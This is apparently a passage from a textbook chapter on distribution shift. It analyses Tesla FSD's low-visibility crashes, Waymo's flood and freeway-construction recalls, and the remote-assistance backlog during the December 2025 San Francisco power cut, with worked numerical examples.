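A camera-based system can fail in fog for two reasons. The model may have trained on too few foggy pictures, so that it misses a car that is faint but visible, a problem that more training data can fix. The fog may also have blocked so much of the light from the car ahead that the picture contains almost no trace of it, in which case more training data won't help.

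Missing data and missing signal both begin as covariate shift, as when a car first drives in snow. With missing data, P(y|x) is still informative but the model has learned it badly, whereas with missing signal, P(y|x) itself becomes uncertain. For example, if a certain blank grey picture comes from an empty road 98% of the time and from a road with a stopped car 2% of the time, a perfect model would give a 2% chance of a car. Training on another million grey pictures would make that estimate more precise, but the model still couldn't tell which of the roads had the car.

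A standard approximation gives a rough idea of how quickly fog removes the signal. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which about 5% of an object's contrast with its background remains, then the share left at distance d is

contrast left = e^(−3d/V)

The table applies this to a dark, unlit car in uniform fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The stopping distances assume the same reaction time and hard braking as before.

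| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Contrast left at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 33 m | 14% |
| 50 mph | 69 m | 1.6% |
| 70 mph | 117 m | 0.09% |

At 30 mph, the car ahead is still visible when the driver or the software needs to brake, and a model that misses it there probably needs better training. At 70 mph, less than a thousandth of the contrast is left at that point. Software can recover some faint shapes by averaging neighbouring pixels and successive frames, so there is no sharp limit, but the patchiness of real fog soon hides differences this small. Lit tail lamps would be visible from further away. The surest remedy is to slow down, which brings the stopping distance back within the cameras' range.

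Tesla publicly argues that FSD is safe because of the amount of data the company has. In one of the posts that NHTSA quotes, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, however rare. That is about 200 million miles a day, which must include a good deal of fog. If the training data contain plenty of pictures taken in fog, missing data is a less likely explanation for the crashes, and the case may involve little distribution shift. But the fleet's mileage doesn't show how many of these pictures Tesla selected and labelled for training.

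A lack of usable detail in the camera image could explain why FSD did not detect a vehicle ahead, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of a warning. A detector can learn to flag an image that has turned grey or white, even if nobody could find the car in it. Images with only a small unusable area are probably harder to flag. A low sun might hide one stopped car while the lane markings and roadside remain clear. A cloud of dust can also cover the road within a second or two.

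Two of NHTSA's requests could help separate the explanations, although the agency does not distinguish between them itself. In one, the agency asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed in each. In the other, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of its degradation detector, and how many correct and incorrect alarms there were.

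Neither answer alone would show whether poor training or poor pictures were to blame. A short detection range in fog could come from either, and the second request covers the detector's data rather than the data behind the driving model. A more direct test would be to show people the recorded pictures from each crash. If they can find the vehicle ahead and FSD didn't, the pictures contained enough information to detect it. Another test would be to add more foggy examples and retrain. If errors stop falling as the data grow, that suggests the pictures contain little more usable information.

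NHTSA's investigation mostly excludes darkness. The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights can deal with ordinary darkness and wipers with ordinary rain. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has acknowledged that the company's cameras work less well in the dark and that small animals on unlit roads are hard to identify, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

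### Whether radar would help

Radar can supply information that cameras lack. Car radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog with little loss. Radar also measures an object's speed directly. However, its resolution is low, and ordinary car radar cannot always distinguish a bridge or a metal sign from a stopped vehicle.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He wrote that no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras combined with the radar then available. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now common. It also cites reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk at the time that rain or sun could blind the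 cameras and cause crashes.

Musk's argument is most plausible in clear weather, when the camera picture is good and a false radar echo could trigger needless braking. In thick fog the camera provides little information, and even a coarse radar echo from a stopped lorry would be useful. A car with both sensors would therefore have to adjust how much it relies on each as conditions change. To do that well, it would still need to detect when its cameras were degraded.

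Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has requested the test records and internal messages behind it. The contents are not public, but Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations that cameras miss.

### Tesla's answer to glare

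On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability and called it a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA (2026) reports this in a second filing from March 2026 with the same title as the first.

The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a picture processed for viewing. If so, it could recover some detail. In an invented example, each pixel can record brightness up to 10,000 units, and ordinary processing turns everything above 8,000 plain white. A car at 9,000 against a sky at 9,500 would disappear from the processed picture but remain in the raw data. If the sun pushed both above 10,000, the sensor would record 10,000 for both. The method would also help less in fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

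Outsiders cannot yet check how well Tesla's photon counting works. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on the technique on 22 July 2025, including data from low-visibility situations. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) argued that releasing the presentation would help competitors. Two weeks later, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of another response, so there was no public version. NHTSA has since asked which cars and software versions use photon counting, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

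### What Tesla tells drivers, and the state of the case

Drivers choose when to use FSD, so their beliefs about its limits affect how often they use it in fog and glare. A driver who believes it works in all conditions has little reason to take over when fog thickens. NHTSA lists 15 public claims about FSD and asks Tesla whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

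Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. At Tesla's request, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These included the answers on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. The answers on detection distances, training examples and public claims remained due in August. The investigation was still open in October, when Digital Trends reviewed it.

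Version 15 may address both possible causes of the crashes. Teslarati reports that its vision software was trained on millions of internet videos, which could help if the training data had included too little fog. It also reports that the new version handles speed better in bad weather, which could help if the cameras receive too little signal. Tesla says the rate of critical interventions has improved 25-fold, but that figure is not specific to fog or glare, where the gain could be much smaller.

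## Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads and freeway works

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Unlike Tesla, Waymo decides on which roads and in what weather its cars carry passengers. These conditions are called the operational design domain, and Waymo expanded them greatly in 2025 and 2026, adding cities and freeways. Some of its cars then drove into floodwater, and others entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo issued three recalls over these problems in 2026, and in November California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

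### New cities and faster roads

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025 (*Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). Employees and their guests had been taking them for more than a year (KQED, *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*). The company had tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads (*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*). It added freeways in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

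Waymo also expanded to more cities. By November 2026, it served 15 metropolitan areas but offered freeway rides in only five of them (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One of the new cities was San Antonio, Texas, where service began in February across 60 square miles.

Each expansion changes the mix of inputs, and freeways also leave less time to respond. A car that detects a row of cones 100 metres ahead will reach it in about nine seconds at 25 mph, but three and a half seconds at 65 mph. Testing before launch covers common conditions well, but a million miles of testing will include only about ten examples of a condition that occurs once in 100,000 miles, and those ten may look quite different from one another.

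### A car that detected the water and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). KEDT's report of the same title (2026) describes another empty Waymo that became stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

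Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they "may slow but not stop" when they detect floodwater on a faster road, as the company described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because Waymo owns all its cars, the recall is mainly a formal notice to the regulator, NHTSA, that they have a safety defect, and the cars can stay in service.

The car therefore detected the water but responded to it wrongly, so training a detector on more pictures of floods would not by itself have stopped the car. In the Tesla crashes, by contrast, NHTSA suspects that the software failed to detect that its camera images were poor.

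Waymo doesn't explain in its report why the software slowed instead of stopping, but a rule like that could have been sensible in drier places. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because a driver behind may not stop in time. Suppose that driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 2%. If only 1 in 100 of the wet patches the detector flags are actually deep, slowing down and driving through is the better choice. During a Texas storm, 1 in 5 might be deep, and the car should stop, even if the detector works just as well as before. This would be label shift, as with the hospital alarm at two prevalences.

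Waymo's cars had already become stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers inside, including during a storm the previous September, according to Government Technology. If the company had treated those cases as a warning, it might have changed how its cars responded to deep water before opening in San Antonio.

### Keeping cars away from floods

Waymo first responded by narrowing the operational design domain again. On the day of the accident, it changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This is quick and works even if nobody yet knows how to correct the software. But it relies on predicting where roads will flood, and it doesn't help a car that encounters a flood anyway.

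A month later, on 20 May, a journalist in Atlanta took a Waymo that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. Videos showed at least one other car stalled with water near its headlights. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the company then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. All the recalled cars had the interim limits by then, but those limits concerned faster roads, so they may not have covered the streets in Atlanta.

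When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) told it to submit an amended report describing it. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September, after making its weather alerts react faster and improving the software's ability to detect floodwater and change course, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy. The car in the accident had detected the water, but better detection could still help if it lets the software distinguish a deep flood from a large puddle.

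On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of its cars on the road, then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). By then one car was blocking a flooded junction and water had disabled another. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes traffic jams behind cars that could not get through. Stopping at the edge of a flood is safer than driving in, but a stopped car can still block the road.

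### Thirteen events in April and May

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and entered a planned freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, wrote that his car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it (SFist, 2026). The company withdrew its cars from freeways the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

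In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two reasons for the defect. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, software that rates a slow lorry as more dangerous than a gap between cones might steer through the gap, even if it has identified every cone correctly.

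The first reason fits covariate shift fairly well, although Waymo doesn't use the term. Cones and closure signs mean the same on a freeway as on a city street, but they look different when seen from a fast-moving car, at night or among heavy machinery. The second reason is closer to the flood case, because the car may have had the information it needed and still chosen badly.

The software update improved recognition of freeway works, gave them a higher priority and made a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also began using information about planned works to keep cars away from them, and made it easier for remote staff to assist a car that entered a construction zone. Every driverless car received the update between 16 and 29 June.

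Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the return began in Phoenix on 29 July. The earlier date probably refers to driving without paying passengers.

### Eleven more events and a ban

Waymo's next recall, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Citing the federal recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more closed-lane events occurred between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. The table combines these with the events in the June recall.

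| Dates in 2026 | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Passed ramp closure signs and entered planned works in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding traffic back on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives both dates. If these dates are right, the Burlingame incident is separate from the one on 9 November, and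 three cars entered closed lanes twice in five days.

On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. It stressed that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction, and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, but kept testing there with a specialist behind the wheel. At the end of November, it was still developing a remedy for the new recall.

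A second recall on the same day concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall by 6 November.

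### Why the problem came back

Waymo had tried to fix the freeway problem three times by then. It introduced mitigations in Phoenix in April, before the seven events in May, and released an update in June, before the eight in the autumn. On 6 November, it updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three cars entered closed lanes three days later.

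One explanation is that freeway closures take many forms. Workers may close a ramp with a sign, a lane with cones or a whole road with lorries and flashing lights, and police can hold back traffic using only their cars. Suppose the software mishandles 50 unusual kinds of closure and the fleet encounters each about once every ten months, causing about five incidents a month. If engineers perfectly correct the five kinds they saw in the first month, the fix will pass every test based on those incidents, but the other 45 kinds will still cause about 4.5 incidents a month, a reduction of only a tenth.

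The autumn events suggest that a wider range of closures caused the incidents than the spring events had indicated. The spring events fell into two groups, missed ramp signs and gaps between cones. In June, Waymo could reasonably have hoped that these two kinds of closure caused nearly all the incidents, in which case the same effort would have almost ended them.

But new kinds of closure can't explain what happened on 9 November, when the cars entered lanes marked with cones, much as they had in May. Either the June update did not work reliably on the condition it was meant for, or the November closures differed from those in May in some detail, such as the spacing of the cones. The published descriptions are too short to tell which.

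The counts also don't show whether the update helped. There were 13 events in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but by then Waymo had more cars and had added Austin's freeways. If its freeway mileage had doubled, similar counts would mean the rate per freeway mile had roughly halved. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars met in each period, as well as the number they entered.

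Many of the events also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 spring events on two dates. Clusters are to be expected when every car runs much the same software, because a closure that misleads one Waymo is likely to mislead the next. With human drivers, the next one may well read the closure correctly. Zillow had a similar problem when its housing market forecast was wrong for thousands of homes at once. Shared software also lets a good correction reach the whole fleet quickly, as the June update did in two weeks.

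NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier Waymo fix, an update in late 2025, failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan wasn't surprised by the November recalls, given the company's recent history.

### What carries over from one city to another

A robotaxi company cannot start from nothing in each city, so it depends on driving skills that transfer. Many probably do, since a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in Dallas looks much like one in Phoenix, and a red light means the same in both. Problems arise with conditions that are rare in the old cities and more common in the new one.

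Waymo has gained its driving experience mainly in three places. Its safety data through June 2026 covers about 271 million driverless miles in five areas (Waymo).

| Area | Million miles | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 34% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 25% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 3% |

Almost nine in ten of these miles were in Arizona and California, where heavy rain is fairly uncommon. The floods that led to the recall and the May suspensions were in Texas and Georgia. Climate was the difference that mattered here, though the two groups of cities also differ in other ways.

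A company can check transfer as a hospital does, through external validation. It can leave one city out while developing the software, then test the software there and compare the results. This would reveal common differences, such as unfamiliar road markings or a different driving style, but is much less likely to reveal rare ones. If a car meets a dangerous flood once in 500,000 miles on average, a trial of 100,000 miles has only an 18% chance of including one. San Antonio's service opened in late February and the first stranding came in early April, so a trial in a dry winter would also have given little warning.

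The freeway events suggest that lessons from one city don't always help in the next. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at ramps, and Waymo took measures to make them better at recognizing closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area mishandled cones in the middle of the road. The type of road and the form of the closure probably mattered more than unfamiliarity with the city, since Waymo had been driving in both areas for years.

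The comparison would be clearer if Waymo published how many closures and floods its cars encountered in each city and how often they responded correctly. Mileage alone is a poor guide because a million miles driven in dry weather provide almost no information about floods.

### The safety record and what an average can hide

Waymo defends its cars as much safer than human drivers overall. By its own count through June 2026, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer). That works out to about 3 serious-injury crashes instead of about 58, and about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435.

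Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They calculated the human rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven, using the same locations and types of vehicle and road as Waymo's. Waymo's own crashes came from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

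This is strong evidence about ordinary city driving. The gap between 3 and 58 is too large to be luck, and only enormous flaws in the human benchmark could remove it. The evidence about freeways is much weaker, because an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, with data through December 2025, compared its cars with human benchmarks for roads other than freeways. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

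Even an average that included freeways could hide a rare danger. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is in a flood or a freeway construction zone, and that on those miles Waymo's cars have serious crashes at 100 times the average human rate. Human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes over all the miles, so the expected number from the dangerous miles is

58 × 1/10,000 × 100 ≈ 0.6

Less than one extra crash would lower the overall reduction from 95% to about 94%. That change would be hard to notice in the total, even though the car would be very dangerous for passengers in construction zones.

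Waymo's figure for construction zones has the same weakness. In May, the company said that its cars safely passed through such zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 spring events were about one in every 29,000 passages. But most of those passages were presumably on city streets. If only 1% were on freeways, the cars wrongly entered a freeway closure about once in every 290 freeway passages.

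Waymo also points out that none of the autumn events caused a collision or an injury, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". But 11 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The clusters weaken the evidence further, because cars that enter the same closure on the same night aren't independent tests.

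The number of incidents can also rise while the cars get safer. A Los Angeles Times analysis, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. Incidents at freeway closures could likewise become more numerous but less frequent per mile, so a few well-known videos don't prove that the software is getting worse.

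The ban is nonetheless easier to defend than a ban on the whole service would be. The safety record supports keeping the cars on city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, but it is much weaker evidence about the freeways that California closed to them. The closure will, however, make some rides longer, and some passengers may drive themselves instead. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, so a lower crash rate averaged over every mile would not be enough.

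## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked streets, and a few of them held up fire crews and an ambulance. The software mostly had the right rule for dark junctions, whereas the floods and freeway works of 2026 exposed mistakes in how the cars drove. But the cars also relied on remote staff to confirm what they should do, and the staff received far more requests than they could answer.

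### From the substation fire to the suspension

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. on a Saturday, and two hours later about 130,000 customers had no power, according to the utility PG&E, which blamed a fire at a substation (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis alongside the DMV, reports that 829 cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026). The cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to the remote staff rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

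The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. This total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the trouble at dark traffic lights. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo at first refused to publish the number of stops, but released it three weeks after a conference on 9 January. At that conference, its lawyer told a sceptical judge that the number was confidential, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026).

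### Cautious cars and a shared pool of helpers

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The helper sends a signal about the safest action but doesn't steer the car, which then normally proceeds.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, there was fewer than one for every four crossings. But the requests arrived together and formed a backlog. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment and wrote that they had worked in smaller outages.

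At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It declined there to say how many assistants it had for each car in operation. The assistants presumably served every city where Waymo operated, and its whole fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage.

### How the queue forms

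An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars each reach a junction every two minutes, which makes 400 crossings a minute, and a helper needs 30 seconds to answer a request. The average number of busy helpers is

busy helpers = crossings per minute × share that need a request × minutes per request

On an ordinary day, cars send a request at 1% of crossings, which keeps 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2 helpers busy. In a power cut, the share rises to 20%, and the same number of crossings keeps 40 helpers busy.

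The company has 10 helpers on duty, five times what it needs on an ordinary day. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute.

| Crossings with a request | Helpers needed | Cars stopped, with 10 helpers | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2 | 30 seconds |
| 4% | 8 | 8 | 30 seconds |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 20% | 40 | 600 | 30 minutes |

In the last row, a car drives for about 10 minutes between requests. The helpers release only 20 cars a minute, so about 200 cars are driving at any moment and the other 600 are waiting. At that rate, the helpers need half an hour to work through 600 cars.

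The table leaves out random bunching, which would cause some delays even at 4%. Still, most of the delays appear suddenly, once requests exceed what the helpers can answer. An outage that quadruples the requests has almost no effect, while one that raises them tenfold stops half the fleet. Waymo's good results in smaller outages were therefore weak evidence of how its cars would do in a large one.

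In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. This can make the queue for help worse, because if a helper answers the second car in a line, neither car can move until someone answers the first.

### A familiar condition, all at once

This was covariate shift. Dark traffic lights, a known condition, had become much more common, but the right way to cross a junction with one had not changed. Training the cars on more pictures of dark lights would probably have helped little, unless it made them confident enough to send fewer requests.

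The number of dark lights doesn't fully explain the rise in requests, because many lights had been out since early afternoon and the requests surged only at about 5 p.m. Waymo told the March hearing that the checks built up as the outage continued into the evening. The sun had also just set, and traffic was close to gridlock. Either could have made the cars less certain at each junction, so that a larger share of dark lights led to a request, though Waymo doesn't give this as a reason.

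Staffing for rare, scattered requests works only if cars need help largely independently of one another. In the example, an average of two requests are open on an ordinary day. If they arrive independently, more than 10 will be open at once for only about four minutes a year, so 10 helpers seem enough. This calculation doesn't hold in a power cut, when hundreds of cars have the same reason to request help in the same hour. Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but they don't have to wait for a helper to become free.

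Nurses who received sepsis alerts in April 2020 had a similar problem, because the number of alerts increased without any increase in staff. Nurses can ignore an alert, though, while a robotaxi stays in the road as it waits.

### Whether the mobile network failed

The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and several experts told reporters that the cars had probably lost contact with the remote staff. Smith raised the same possibility but called it speculation. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the staff's advice, or that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests.

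Waymo attributes the stoppages to the volume of requests for remote help. The figures mostly support this, because nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch them, which suggests they could still reach a helper. Weak coverage may have slowed some answers. A complete loss of signal would be a more serious failure than a backlog, because extra helpers would not fix it.

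### Blocked crews and a second queue

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third car. Seven of the reports involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The agency believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded, but it accepts that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

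Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services also had a queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The hotline was meant to help when a car got stuck, but the power cut that overloaded the helpers overloaded it too.

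Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The timing supports him, since reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, perhaps because the cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot. Waymo said at the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It could have refused new bookings while it finished those trips.

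Other critics thought Waymo should have expected the problem. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that this was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. She calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Smith writes that he and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. Wansley co-wrote a paper, dated two months before the outage, proposing that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

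Smith also questions how engineers classify such cars. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help. He argues that a car may belong at level 3 if it instead pauses in a traffic lane until help arrives, in a way a human driver would not.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out to notify its cars there that the traffic lights are dark because of a power cut. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the March hearing that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for remote assistance, so that it can respond sooner.

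Reducing requests is much cheaper than hiring enough helpers for the worst day. If the share of crossings with a request falls from 20% to 2% in the example, the company needs 4 helpers instead of 40. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had defended Waymo on similar grounds, saying the cars could have resolved the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the check.

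Without the checks, nobody catches a car's mistake before it enters the junction. Suppose the cars would have sent 1,400 requests on a day like 20 December. If helpers overrule one request in 1,000, removing the checks allows one or two bad crossings, and if they overrule one in 20, it allows 70. Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include how often helpers overrule the cars, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the checks provided.

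The change also covers only dark traffic lights. Koopman worried most about an earthquake, which could cause a surge of requests about rubble, closed roads and crowds as well.

### The Fourth of July and the new rules

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. Several robotaxis stalled in the traffic and some reportedly ran out of battery power, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The jam also delayed the tow trucks, and some removals took three to four hours. A single event had again stopped many cars at once, and the people responsible for clearing them could not keep up. The incident did not test the update for dark traffic lights, because a crowd caused it.

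Lurie then asked the state to make companies "prove it before you deploy it". Under his proposal, described in News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), companies would have to show that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city and withstand surges in traffic. He also backed a federal bill on how robotaxis perform in emergencies. Waymo has since paused its service as a precaution at least once, when forecasters expected storms in the Bay Area at Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

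California had already approved stricter rules in April, and work on them had begun before the power cut. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks.

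The rules also require companies to report cars that become immobilised in a traffic lane, and to state whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. This should make fleet-wide failures easier to spot. However, the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines immobilised cars as only those that someone has to retrieve or drive away. More than 96% of the long stops on 20 December would not count, because those cars eventually drove on. A car that waits 20 minutes for an answer can still block an ambulance. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

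California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed Senate Bill 1246, which requires remote operators to live in the United States and hold American driving licences, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تشدد الرقابة على الروبوتاكسي بعد تعطيل مركبات الطوارئ*. Companies will also need local technicians, and will have to tell the authorities where their cars are during a large-scale failure. The law takes effect in July 2028.

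As introduced by a state senator, the bill would also have set ratios for remote operators (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). A ratio helps only if it allows for the worst day. In the example above, one helper for every 80 cars is five times as many as an ordinary day requires, but the power cut requires one for every 20.

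## Telling a shift apart from other causes of failure

A model can fail for several reasons besides distribution shift, and fixing the wrong one may leave the problem in place. In the San Francisco power cut, the junctions had changed, but a shortage of remote helpers caused much of the disruption. The failure behind Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 began with a software change, though it could easily be mistaken for a shift.

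### Five rival causes

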